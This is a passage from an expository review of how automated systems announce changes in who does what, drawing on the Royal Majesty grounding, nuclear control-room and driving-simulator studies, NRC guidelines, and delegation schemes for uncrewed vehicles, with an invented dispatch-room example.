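In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island while its officers were monitoring a highly automated system. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board and was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

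The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct the course for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading, speed and last known position. These estimates did not account for the wind and current that were pushing the ship west.

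The change left a task that no one was handling, much like call 5 in the dispatch room. The automation had stopped correcting for drift, and for more than 33 hours the officers did not know that anyone needed to do it.

The change was not completely silent. The equipment had several ways of signalling it, and each one failed for a different reason.

| Signal | How long it lasted | Why it didn't help |
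|---|---|---|
| Chirps from the GPS receiver, like a wristwatch alarm | 1 second in total | The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, where officers probably couldn't hear it |
| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver's small screen | Continuously | Officers read the coordinates on the screen without taking in the letters |
| A marker in the receiver's data showing that the position was invalid | Continuously | The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check the marker |
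| A switch for an external alarm | Depended on the alarm attached | The installer had not connected one |
| The autopilot's own loud position alarm | It never sounded | It compared two estimates that shared the same error |

The position alarm was the one the officers relied on. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position, *p*ₐ, and compared it with the position from the GPS receiver, *p*ᵣ. The alarm sounded if the two were more than 200 metres apart:

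|*p*ᵣ − *p*ₐ| > 200 m

This check was reasonable while the antenna worked, because *p*ᵣ came from satellites and *p*ₐ came from the ship's own instruments. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same heading and speed, so they agreed almost perfectly no matter how far the ship drifted from them.

The officers had learned to trust this alarm because it had usually sounded when the GPS signal became unreliable, which sometimes happened for a few minutes. The NTSB suggests that the crew had come to rely mainly on this backup alarm and stopped checking the letters on the receiver, which were meant to be the main warning. The officers knew what the letters meant and had seen them before.

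Other apparent checks had the same flaw. Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the electronic map, which showed the ship on its intended track throughout. In terms of Andre and Degani's test, the main console looked the same in two states that would take the ship to different places.

The officers had evidence from sources other than the GPS receiver, but they interpreted it to fit the map. The chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected a buoy marking the entrance to the shipping lane. The target was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the one he expected. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts later reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead,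 and the second officer did nothing about either report. A separate radio navigation receiver on board showed the correct position at the site of the grounding.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. It also concluded that a proper alarm would have alerted the crew to the antenna problem soon after they left Bermuda.

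### A signal that passes and an indication that stays

The chirps were meant to draw attention to a change as it happened, and the letters were meant to show it to anyone who looked later. A momentary signal doesn't help people who are out of earshot or busy at that moment, while a lasting indication gives them no particular reason to look.

The need for both a sound and a visible label is especially clear on ships. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* worked four-hour watches, so a new officer took over eight times between the chirps and the grounding. Even a clearly audible sound on the first afternoon would have reached only the people on the bridge. Anyone who came on duty later would have needed a colleague's report or a visible label to learn of the change.

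The label also has to be where people work. The officers could do most of their work from the console, which did not indicate dead reckoning. The letters stayed on the receiver's screen for the whole voyage, which satisfies any simple rule that the current mode should always be visible, but when the officers did go to the receiver they were looking for coordinates. Similarly, researchers found that pilots sometimes looked at a mode label in the cockpit without working out what it meant.

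In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to Raytheon, the receiver's manufacturer, the NTSB asked for alarms that continue until someone silences them. Such an alarm lasts longer than a momentary signal and ensures that at least one person responds, but it gives the next officer no lasting indication once it is silenced. The accident report therefore also stated that the critical status of equipment should be visible from the console, and recommended that navigation systems compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when they disagree. That comparison would have addressed the flaw in the position alarm, which a louder speaker could not fix.

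Kaber's *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* describes a later drone experiment that provides some evidence of what a good lasting display can do. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated drone, each using one of three interfaces. The poorest showed system readings without their normal ranges, which operators had to look up in a document. The standard one showed the normal range beside each reading. The enhanced one also displayed an icon when a reading left its range, used colour to show which alarms were most urgent, and changed the colour of each waypoint once the drone had passed it.

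The experimenter asked questions during the flight, such as how fast the drone was going and how much of the mission was complete, without freezing the simulation.

| Interface | Correct answers | Time to detect a warning | Reported workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 82 percent | 9.7 seconds | 49 |
| Standard | 91 percent | 9.8 seconds | 44 |
| Enhanced | 95 percent | 4.1 seconds | 37 |

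People using the enhanced interface knew more about the current state and reported less workload, so a display can carry more information without being more tiring to use. But the interfaces differed in many ways, and some of the drop in workload probably came from the enhanced interface's tools, which measured distances and coordinates for the operator. The experiment also didn't test changes of control, so its results apply more to how people keep track of a system than to how they recover after a handover.

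### What later work recommends

*Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 papers published since 2011. Most of the displays were text labels, often with icons, and designers used flashing, colour and sound to draw attention to changes. Many of the displays had been designed for simpler automation and could no longer represent everything the system could do, but adding to them risked overloading the user.

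Their review also reports more problems with sound than the mine-disposal experiment might suggest. Cockpits are noisy, and one study found that pilots rejected sound as the main way of conveying modes. In a study of automated cars, a sound combined with a symbol on the instrument panel did not communicate the mode well enough. Vibration can convey the mode without taking a driver's eyes off the road, but people may find it annoying. These findings are compatible with those of Kaber and colleagues, who used a small set of cues to mark changes of control in one simulated task, but their result may not carry over to a setting with many modes and many other alarms.

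Dönmez Özkan and colleagues see some promise in systems that predict conflicts between their own behaviour and the user's expectations, and so may be able to prevent them, leaving fewer cases for the display to cover. They doubt that prediction could replace mode displays entirely, especially in unpredictable settings such as mixed traffic. They also found no direct measure of mode awareness. Researchers infer it from questionnaires, eye movements or reactions to a change, mostly in simulators. The only long-term study of everyday use in the review was a six-month study of Tesla drivers.

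Robots were the least studied of the three areas, with 16 of the 103 papers. *I'm Not in the Mode to Help* (2020), which addresses a situation close to the mine-disposal task, developed and tested multisensory displays that convey a robot's current level of automation to a person busy with demanding work. The researchers planned to apply the findings to teams of several people and several robots, where one person's handover can change what everyone else needs to know.

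*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives the most specific advice on announcing changes. It presents fourteen design rules, drawn from a review of 120 articles and revised after two rounds of trials with practitioners. Under its rule on modes, a system should clearly announce every change and always show the current mode. The display should also explain the system's goal in that mode, how it works, and what conditions will make it switch to another. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* might have learned to watch for the switch to dead reckoning if a line on the console had explained that the receiver would fall back to it after losing the satellites.

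Jalaeian and colleagues also want technology to interrupt people as little as possible, because a misleading interruption can make their decisions worse. This rule is in tension with the NTSB's advice, since an alarm that someone has to silence is a forceful interruption. If it had gone off during every brief loss of signal, the officers might have learned to silence it without looking at the receiver. A designer could reduce this risk by showing a brief loss only on the console and sounding the alarm if the loss continued, since dead reckoning does little harm over a few minutes but can put a ship aground over a day.

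Their final rule covers cases where a system has incorrect information about the world and cannot detect the error. The system won't announce the problem, so the display has to give people a way to notice it. On the bridge, the electronic map could simply have shown a second position from the other radio receiver. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical testing.

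## Saying what and saying why: nuclear control rooms and cars

The icons and earcons in the mine-disposal experiment showed who had control of the robot, but not why control had changed. Speech can convey both. To find out what the reason adds, researchers have compared people who heard only what a machine was doing with people who also heard why, among licensed operators in nuclear control rooms and students in a driving simulator.

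### Spoken reports in the control room

Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, and Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, ran three experiments on transparency in nuclear control rooms. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe the experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of transparency studies. All the participants were licensed operators, whereas most experiments in the field use students or members of the public.

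In the first two experiments, automation handled individual pieces of equipment while the operators ran the plant and responded to disturbances. In the third, automation carried out a cold start-up of the entire plant. The operators watched and stepped in when something interrupted the start-up.

| Experiment | What the more transparent version added | Awareness | Perceived workload | Performance |
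|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic activity shown next to each component, and detailed displays of the automatic controllers | No difference | Lower | Faster responses, more problems detected, more goals achieved |
| 2 | Spoken and visual information about the automation's activities | Higher when the speech included reasons | Lower | As in experiment 1 |
| 3 | Separate displays of the automation's current step, alerts, planned actions and history | No difference | No difference | No more goals achieved, fewer problems detected, fewer checks made |

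In the second experiment, some operators heard no spoken reports, and others heard behavioural reports, which told them what equipment had failed. The rest heard reports that were both behavioural and diagnostic, which also told them why it had failed. Operators who heard the diagnostic information reported better awareness than those who heard behavioural reports alone or no speech.

The cause might matter so much because different causes call for different responses. Suppose a voice reports only that a pump has stopped. The operator still has to find out whether the pump broke, lost power, or stopped because the automation was protecting it. If the voice adds that the automation stopped the pump because a bearing was overheating, the operator knows that the stop was deliberate and that restarting the pump could damage it.

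The awareness scores call for some caution because operators in the first two experiments rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. This is a serious limitation for research on silent changes, because people who miss a change may still rate their awareness highly, as Ana would have in the dispatch room just before she ignored call 5.

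The improvements in performance don't depend on self-ratings, but they came with the transparent interfaces as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether spoken reasons made operators faster.

In the third experiment, operators had more information about the automation and noticed less about the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may have lacked the capacity to monitor both at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The experiment changed the kind of automation as well as where its activity was displayed, so it's hard to know which change removed the benefit. Still, the result suggests that designers should put information about the automation where operators are already looking, which was also a lesson of the *Royal Majesty*.

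Skraaning and Jamieson are cautious about the wider evidence. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear* (2020), they and Jeffrey Joe examined tests of Chen and colleagues' three-level model, in which level 2 is the agent's reasoning, and concluded that it was too early to call the model validated. Performance only sometimes improved as the model predicted, and the effects on awareness were small or absent. Designers had also put different information at the same level, so two experiments on "reasoning" may have tested different things.

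The same authors describe an opposing idea of transparency, in which the automation works so smoothly that people don't notice it. Hiding automation could free operators to concentrate on the plant, but the argument for doing so depends on strong assurance that the automation won't fail. As a warning, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers deliberately hid an automatic flight control function from pilots. That function contributed to two fatal crashes.

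### A voice the whole crew can hear

Nuclear operators work in crews, and each may be looking at a different screen. A spoken message can reach everyone in the room, not just whoever is looking at a particular workstation.

A spoken announcement also lets people know what their colleagues have been told. If Ana reads on her screen that the assistant now divides calls by urgency, she can't tell whether Ben has read it too. If they both hear the announcement, she can act on the new division without checking with him. A colleague who knows the stated reason is wrong can also object before the others rely on it.

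Studies of human crews make this plausible. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) discuss several of them in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In simulated emergencies, nuclear crews performed better when members spoke up about changes they had noticed and when they kept to three-way communication, in which the listener repeats a message and the speaker confirms it. Miller and Funk found that helicopter crews spent about a third of their time talking about plans, responsibilities and their understanding of the situation. They concluded that an automated teammate should be able to explain what it is doing and why.

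But Skraaning and Jamieson varied what the voice reported, not who could hear it, so their results don't show that a shared voice works better than the same words on private screens.

Speech also has drawbacks. It interrupts everyone, including people the message doesn't concern, and it competes with the crew's own conversation. Spoken messages also disappear, like the chirps on the *Royal Majesty*, so the next shift needs a written record. O'Hara and Higgins cite research in which prompts that came too quickly added to operators' workload, while prompts that came too rarely left them without information they needed. Letting the operators control the pace helped, but that would suit routine reports better than news of a change that takes effect immediately.

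### A car that brakes by itself

Drivers have much less time than control room crews. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked automatically to avoid a collision. The 64 participants were university students aged 18 to 27 with driving licences. They sat in part of a real Ford Mustang, facing three large screens, and drove for about half an hour on a 12-kilometre course through city streets, suburbs and a highway.

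Each student experienced one of the four conditions. When debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared, the car braked, and in three of the conditions a voice also gave a message. The researchers intended the message as advance notice, although only about a second separated it from the braking.

| Message | Wording | Average number of times the car left the edge of the road | Drivers' feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
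| None | | About the same as with the reason alone | Between best and worst |
| Action only | "Car is braking" | 2.81, the most | Between best and worst |
| Reason only | "Obstacle ahead" | About the same as with no message | Best |
| Action and reason | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 1.06, the fewest | Worst |

Koo and colleagues call the action message "how" and the reason "why".

The students drove most safely when they heard both the action and the reason for it. They drove worst when they heard only the action, so an incomplete message may be worse than no message. Hearing only the reason had the same effect as hearing no message.

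This result rests on one of six measures. The researchers found no significant differences in the other five: collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic light violations and driving time. If the six measures were independent, and each had a 5 percent chance of differing by luck, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The p-value for road edge excursions was well below the 5 percent significance threshold, so the difference may be real, but it needs to be replicated before it is used to design cars.

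After the drive, students rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had felt. They felt best with the reason alone and worst with the full message, even though they drove most safely with it. Koo and colleagues think the full message gave drivers too much to process at once. The anxious drivers may also have been more alert, which would be useful near an obstacle.

The students also rated how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car seemed. Messages that included a reason raised the combined score from 21.4 to 24.3, a little over half a standard deviation. Drivers could therefore think better of a car that gave reasons even if its messages made them uneasy. However, the combined score includes "dominant", which drivers may not have meant as praise.

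Koo and colleagues conclude that a car should tell the driver both what it is doing and why when safety is at stake, and might give only the reason at other times. A company that chose its messages by asking customers what they liked would probably give only the reason in both cases.

### Why "Car is braking" might make people steer badly

The car controlled only the brakes and the driver always steered, yet the differences appeared in the steering. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive about everything, including steering.

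If so, the message gave drivers correct information about one task but a false impression of who was responsible for another. But the researchers didn't ask drivers who they thought was responsible for the steering, so this explanation remains a guess. They also suggest that drivers who heard only the action may have wondered why the car was braking, and so were less aware of what was happening around them.

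It is also hard to treat the experiment as a test of explanations because "Obstacle ahead" both explains the braking and gives a warning that a passenger could give in a car with no automation. The phrase may have helped by directing drivers' eyes to the hazard rather than by helping them understand the car.

The control room reports also explain more than the automation's behavior, since knowing the cause of an equipment failure is useful to an operator whether or not the automation responded to it. In both settings, the benefit of "why" might therefore come partly from learning about conditions outside the automation. An assistant's reason for changing the division of work could be less useful if it concerned only the assistant's own calculations.

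The two groups also reacted differently to the extra information. The nuclear operators reported lower workload with the more transparent interfaces, while the drivers disliked the fullest message. The drivers were students with no special training in the system, and they had only moments to take in a sentence during an emergency. Licensed operators know their plant well and may have saved effort by not having to diagnose the fault themselves. No operators received a reason without the action, so the control room study can't show whether they would have preferred that shorter message, as the drivers did.

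### From a single action to a new rule

In both sets of experiments, the spoken message was about a particular event, either a failure in the plant or a car about to brake. Neither set tested a change of allocation strategy. Some of the lessons probably apply to such a change, but others don't.

The danger of an incomplete announcement probably does apply. Suppose the dispatch assistant announces, "I am now taking minor calls from the whole city." This is true, but Ana could easily believe the assistant is still taking urgent calls from the East. The announcement should also state which tasks now belong to people, for example, "Ana, you now have urgent calls from the North and the East."

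The drivers' preference for the reason alone is a poor guide to what an assistant should say when it changes how work is divided. They didn't need to hear "Car is braking" because the braking was obvious, and the researchers had already told them that the car would brake only for safety. A change of rule may have no noticeable effect until the next task arrives. If the assistant said only "Ten urgent calls are waiting," Ana would have a reason but wouldn't know what the assistant had decided to do.

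She could work out the rest only if the team had agreed on it beforehand. Koo and colleagues make a similar point about "Obstacle ahead", which works as a short form because drivers know it also means the car will brake. If Ana and Ben had learned that the assistant always divides the work by urgency when ten urgent calls are waiting, the same short message would give them the reason and the new rule.

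A driver who misses a message about one stop can catch the next message at the next obstacle. But a new rule stays in force after it is announced, so it also needs to stay on a display that the whole team can check.

Researchers would also need different measures, because self-rated awareness and lane keeping don't measure whether a person has understood a new rule. They could announce the change with or without a reason and later ask participants who would take the next task. To test whether the reason had helped, they could then remove the condition that caused the change and ask whether the old rule should return.

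### What the nuclear regulator advises

O'Hara and Higgins call a particular division of work between operators and automation a "configuration", and knowing which one is active "configuration awareness". They reproduce five guidelines from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on adaptive automation, which changes how work is divided. The guidelines help NRC staff review designs but aren't legally binding.

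Two of the guidelines recommend defining everyone's roles in advance and giving operators controls for changing the automation. The other three are about notification. The examples below apply them to the invented dispatch room.

| What the system should do | Possible message |
|---|---|
| Warn operators before a change they didn't request, with enough time to override it if necessary | "Calls will be divided by urgency in two minutes. Press Block to keep the current districts." |
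| Identify what triggered the change and how the automation has changed | "Ten urgent calls are waiting. The assistant will take minor calls from the whole city. Ana will take urgent calls from the North and East, and Ben from the South." |
| Confirm that the change has happened | "Calls are now divided by urgency." |

Together they cover the announcement, the explanation and the moment responsibility moves. If people got only a single message halfway through the change, they might not know whether it meant the change was about to happen or already had.

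The amount of warning people need depends on the task. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment with a fault management system that, at its highest level of automation, carried out its own plan unless the operator objected within 45 seconds. A car about to hit a pedestrian can't wait that long. For such emergencies, they cite a recommendation that the automation act without permission, so any explanation has to come during or after the event.

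Confirmation matters because people can also believe in a change that never happened. O'Hara and Higgins cite work by Silva and Hansman that distinguishes three ways a person's beliefs can part from the actual mode:

- The automation changes mode, but the person believes it is still in the old one.
- The automation stays in the same mode, but the person believes it has changed.
- The automation changes mode, but the person believes it has changed to a different one.

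Silva and Hansman recommend a conspicuous display for the first problem, training and cross-checks for the second, and both for the third. A warning in advance could cause the second problem. If Ben presses Block after Ana has heard the warning, she may believe the urgency rule is in force when the assistant is still using districts. The NRC's guideline on confirmation covers changes that take place, so a designer would also need to add an announcement that the change had been cancelled.

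Even good announcements would be hard to bear if the assistant changed rules often. If it switched rules whenever the queue reached ten urgent calls and switched back at nine, one caller could trigger a new round of messages. O'Hara and Higgins compare this to "chattering" alarms, which go on and off as a reading hovers around its limit. A designer could reduce the problem by having the assistant switch at ten and switch back only when the queue fell to five, or by keeping each rule in force for a minimum time. O'Hara and Higgins found no research establishing how long that minimum should be, or how many configurations an operator can keep track of.

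Other agencies give less complete advice. NASA's standard for spacecraft requires the system to inform operators when the level of automation changes, but the requirement that O'Hara and Higgins quote doesn't call for a warning beforehand. The FAA's human factors standard advises against unexpected changes, and also recommends that adaptive automation start when a user has begun to ignore a critical amount of information. These recommendations are difficult to combine because someone who is already missing information may also miss the announcement of a change. A spoken announcement might be noticed when another line of text would not, especially if a colleague can hear and repeat it.

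These questions are becoming more pressing for the NRC. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), an agency review, says new plants, particularly advanced and small modular reactors, are expected to be highly automated and to give operators different roles and responsibilities. O'Hara and Higgins caution that most research on adaptive automation has used simple simulations and people with little training, so designers will need to test their announcements with real crews.

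## Uncrewed vehicles: agreeing on the division of work beforehand

A person supervising several uncrewed vehicles may be too busy to take in announcements made during the work, like those in control rooms and cars, and a vehicle that has lost radio contact can't send them. Christopher Miller, a researcher at the US company Smart Information Flow Technologies, argues that people should therefore learn much of what they need to know about the division of work before the work begins.

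### The case for telling people early

Organisations often introduce automation because people have more to do than they can manage. Following what the automation does also takes attention, so Miller argues in *Delegation and transparency* (2014) that it usually can't save people mental work if they have to stay aware of everything it is doing and why. Messages burden people most when they are busiest, which is often when an assistant changes what it does. Miller concludes that much of the information should be given at quieter times, in training and planning before the work and in reviews after it.

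Miller gives the example of a reconnaissance drone. The supervisor and the drone share a plan in which it flies towards the search area for an hour and searches for another hour. It then watches any target it has found, or flies on to an exit point if there is none. Forty-five minutes into the mission, the supervisor knows roughly where the drone is, why it is there and what it will do next, without having received any messages. If it later reports only that it has found a target, she can work out that it will stay and watch.

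A review after the mission can improve people's expectations for the next one, though it comes too late to correct anything in the mission just finished. Miller cites a meta-analysis of 46 samples in which debriefing raised effectiveness by about 25 percent on average. This evidence is indirect, because the debriefs covered people's work rather than an automated teammate's.

Miller had no experiment to support the proposal but offered predictions for others to test. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, have built on the proposal in a system for defending against small drones. They want operators to learn about the automation in training, in a briefing before each mission, during the mission and in a debrief, and they have designed an experiment to measure the benefit.

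Training alone may not be enough, because some of the airline pilots in the simulated flight to San Francisco understood the autothrottle but didn't use that knowledge when they needed it.

### Calling a play

A playbook turns prior agreement into something people can use quickly. A football team learns a set of named plays in training, so a coach can direct all the players with a few words. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a prototype that applies the idea to uncrewed combat aircraft:

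1. The operator calls a play by choosing a type of mission, such as "Airfield Denial". The software has a model of what this involves: flying in, attacking and flying out, perhaps with a strike on air defences as well.
2. The operator fills in what the play requires, which here is a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. The operator can limit the details further, for example by choosing the aircraft, telling them to fly in formation or fixing points on the route. The automation decides whatever the operator leaves open.
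4. The operator presses "Finish Plan". A planning program completes the plan or reports that it can't, perhaps because the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel.
5. Control software carries out the plan, and another program makes small adjustments along the way. Both have to stay within the limits the operator set.

The prototype covered planning before a mission, and Miller's team was still working on calling plays in flight. An operator in a hurry could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, and one with more time could specify every step. Either way, the operator and the software must understand the play alike. Miller and Parasuraman therefore argue in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007) that delegation requires a shared, hierarchical model of the tasks.

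A play also reduces how much the operator needs to hear. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, compares it to a contract in which the supervisor agrees not to blame the subordinate for anything it does within the agreed limits. Messages can then be mainly about departures from the plan. Similarly, senior anaesthetists who oversee several colleagues review the plans at the start, hear regular updates, and let colleagues interrupt them when something departs significantly from the plan.

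### What happens outside the plan

Prior agreement covers only changes that someone has foreseen. For other changes, Miller relies largely on a duty to report. Miller lists five ways to delegate, illustrated here with invented examples from the dispatch room.

| What the supervisor provides | Example | What the assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Answer every minor call within five minutes." | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
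| A plan | "Take calls from the East first, then from the South." | Follow it, or report that it can't |
| Something to avoid | "Don't send out the last free ambulance." | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | "Pass every call about a child to a dispatcher." | Do it, or report that it can't |
| A policy | "Urgent calls matter more than minor ones." | Do as well as possible by these priorities |

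A policy is the most useful of the five when nobody can predict what will happen, but it is the only one without a duty to report. An assistant can always do its best to follow a set of priorities, so it has no clear point of failure at which it should notify someone. It could redivide the calls several times in a shift while following the same policy. Ana and Ben would need a further rule requiring it to announce every new division.

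Automation with this duty can still report only the departures it detects. The duty would not have produced a warning on the *Royal Majesty*, because the autopilot's data showed the ship on track.

Silence can also mislead. If a team agrees that no news means the plan is on course, a drone with a broken radio will seem to be doing well. Short status reports at agreed times would let the team notice the failure.

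Some foreseen changes need a message too. The supervisor of the reconnaissance drone knows that after two hours it will either watch a target or fly on, but she won't know which until she is told whether it found one. Prior agreement makes that message much shorter. Reports of unexpected events will also tend to arrive when people are busy dealing with those events, which is the problem Miller set out to avoid.

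Miller also acknowledges that instructions always leave something unsaid. A coach doesn't have to tell football players not to shoot their opponents, because the players share the rules of the game and of their society. Machines have only the background rules built into them, such as an alert when a drone's fuel falls to a set level. A supervisor who is wrong about those rules can be surprised by a machine that is doing exactly what she asked.

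### Working agreements

A play mainly settles how the automation will do a job, whereas a working agreement settles who gets the job. It is a set of rules, fixed in advance, about which tasks may move between people and automation, when they may move and who has to give permission. Ana and Ben's agreement might look like this:

| Task | When it may move | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
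| Minor calls from the North and South | To the assistant when ten urgent calls are waiting, and back when the number falls to five | Nobody's, but the assistant announces both switches |
| Urgent calls from the East | From the assistant to Ana when ten urgent calls are waiting | Ana's, and the assistant keeps the calls until she accepts |
| Choosing which of two urgent calls gets the last ambulance | Never, because a dispatcher always decides | Not applicable |

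With the second rule in place, somebody would have answered call 5, because it would have had an owner until Ana accepted it.

The hardest choice is when to require permission. Asking each time makes it likely that someone knows about the change, but it also interrupts people. Researchers have studied this trade-off with Army pilots. A veto period, which designers have tried in air traffic control, lets a change go ahead unless somebody objects.

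Some existing systems follow rules of this kind. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe THAAD, a US missile defence system that automates much of the information gathering and the choice of response but leaves a person in control of carrying the response out. Miller mentions drones that return to a designated point if they lose the control signal. The case for prior agreement is strongest here, because the drone may be unable to announce the change of mode while the link is down, so the operator has to know about it beforehand.

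In the counter-drone system that Barber and colleagues describe, the automation sometimes has authority to act against a threat by itself. This can confuse operators who don't know when it has that authority. The researchers propose showing which actions the automation may take against each drone, which rule of engagement allows them, and how the permissions will change as the drone moves. Operators could then see when the automation is about to gain authority to act by itself.

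Teams also need a shared language for describing the division of work they are agreeing to. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes one based on levels of automation and design patterns for teams.

### An aid that switched on halfway through the mission

No agreement can specify in advance exactly when a particular person will fall behind. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested an aid that switched on when the operator's own performance was poor.

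Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot in five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. They identified targets found by the drone, told the robot what to do when it stopped, and acknowledged radio calls addressed to them. They also watched a map on which a target's icon moved without warning eight times in each mission, and pressed the space bar whenever they noticed a move. The researchers measured situation awareness by asking questions over the radio, such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector, while the simulation kept running.

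In the first experiment, 16 people did all this without automated help. They noticed 35 percent of the moves that occurred while they were identifying targets, but only 13 percent of those that occurred when the robot stopped and its status bar flashed. This partly supports Miller's premise, because people noticed less of what happened elsewhere when a signal drew their attention. But the flash also came with a new task, which may account for part of the difference.

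Another 16 people took part in the main experiment. The aid was a program that identified the drone's targets for them. Each person completed four missions in each of three conditions:

- **Manual.** The aid stayed off.
- **Static.** The aid switched on for everyone halfway through the mission.
- **Adaptive.** Halfway through, the computer checked how many of the first four icon moves the person had noticed. It switched the aid on if the score fell short of a 50 percent threshold.

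The researchers told operators at the outset that the aid might switch on. Just before it did, operators heard and read a message that it was now available. As the researchers describe it, the message did not include a reason, and operators could hardly have worked out the reason themselves, because the trigger depended on changes they had missed.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
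| Icon moves noticed in the second half | 22.6 percent | 42.9 percent | 57.8 percent |
| Awareness questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7 percent | 58.2 percent | 65.6 percent |
| Reported workload for the whole mission (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help improved all three measures. Adaptive help was significantly better than static help for noticing icon moves and for workload, but not for awareness. Operators noticed about 35 percent more icon moves with adaptive help than with static help. The paper gives this gain as 54 percent in one place, which doesn't match its averages.

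The researchers credit the advantage to giving help only to those who needed it, but the aid hardly ever did anything different in the two conditions. When the radio task was hard, it switched on for everyone in the adaptive condition. When the radio task was easy, it stayed off for three people in their first mission and for one in the second. It therefore switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the static ones. Suppose that operators noticed every icon move in the other four missions, and performed at the static average in the 60. The adaptive average would then have been higher than the static one by only

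(4 ÷ 64) × (100 − 42.9) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

The actual difference was 14.9 points. The statistical results were also the same when the researchers excluded the people whose aid had stayed off. Something other than tailoring, possibly chance, must explain most of the difference.

Parasuraman and colleagues also report that the 13 people who needed the aid in the easier condition caught up with the three who didn't. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the aid. Each person was scored on only four icon moves, so noticing one more raised their score by 25 points, and some of the low scorers had probably been unlucky.

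The experiment is good evidence that an announced aid can help a busy operator. It can't show how much the announcement contributed, because the aid never switched on without one. The aid also stayed on until the end of the mission, so nobody had to take the task back.

### Who should start the change

Critics object that adaptive automation makes a system less predictable. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, warn that if a system adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, the harm from this unpredictability may outweigh the benefit of the automation. They conclude that the user should control the adaptation.

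In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, however, the aid switched on with the operators' knowledge but without their approval. The warning therefore supports announcing changes as much as letting people decide on them.

Leaving changes to people avoids most surprises, but it adds a decision at a busy moment and requires people to recognise that they need help. The best argument for letting the machine start the change is that they may not recognise it. The operators who missed most of the icon moves couldn't tell how many they had missed, so they might not have switched the aid on in time.

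Plays are mission templates that let the operator decide more quickly how to divide the work with automation. Freedy and colleagues designed an interface with plays for missions such as surveillance or finding roadside bombs. The operator has to fill in some details and can leave others to the automation. They list extra workload and time lost in switching tasks as possible problems to investigate. Their design also lets mission events or the operator's performance switch automation on, so it combines changes made by the operator with changes triggered automatically.

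A working agreement can also combine them. Ana and Ben decide during a quiet hour what should happen when ten urgent calls are waiting, and the assistant makes the switch when the queue reaches that number. They have approved the rule, so they don't have to approve each use of it. The assistant still needs to announce the switch, because they may both be looking away from the queue when the tenth call arrives.

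### What 35 controlled studies found

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 that compared a changeable division of work with fixed automation or manual work. Johnson reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Positive values favour the changeable division.

| Outcome | Average effect (*g*) | 95 percent confidence interval |
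|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures, including situation awareness | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.50 means that the average person with a changeable division of work reported less workload than about 69 percent of the comparison group.

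These averages can't show whether adaptive or adaptable automation works better, because Johnson pooled studies of both. The review's direct comparison comes from individual experiments by Sauer and colleagues. Under high stress, people who controlled the changes used more active strategies and felt more confident. Automation triggered by poor performance sometimes increased perceived workload, fatigue and anxiety.

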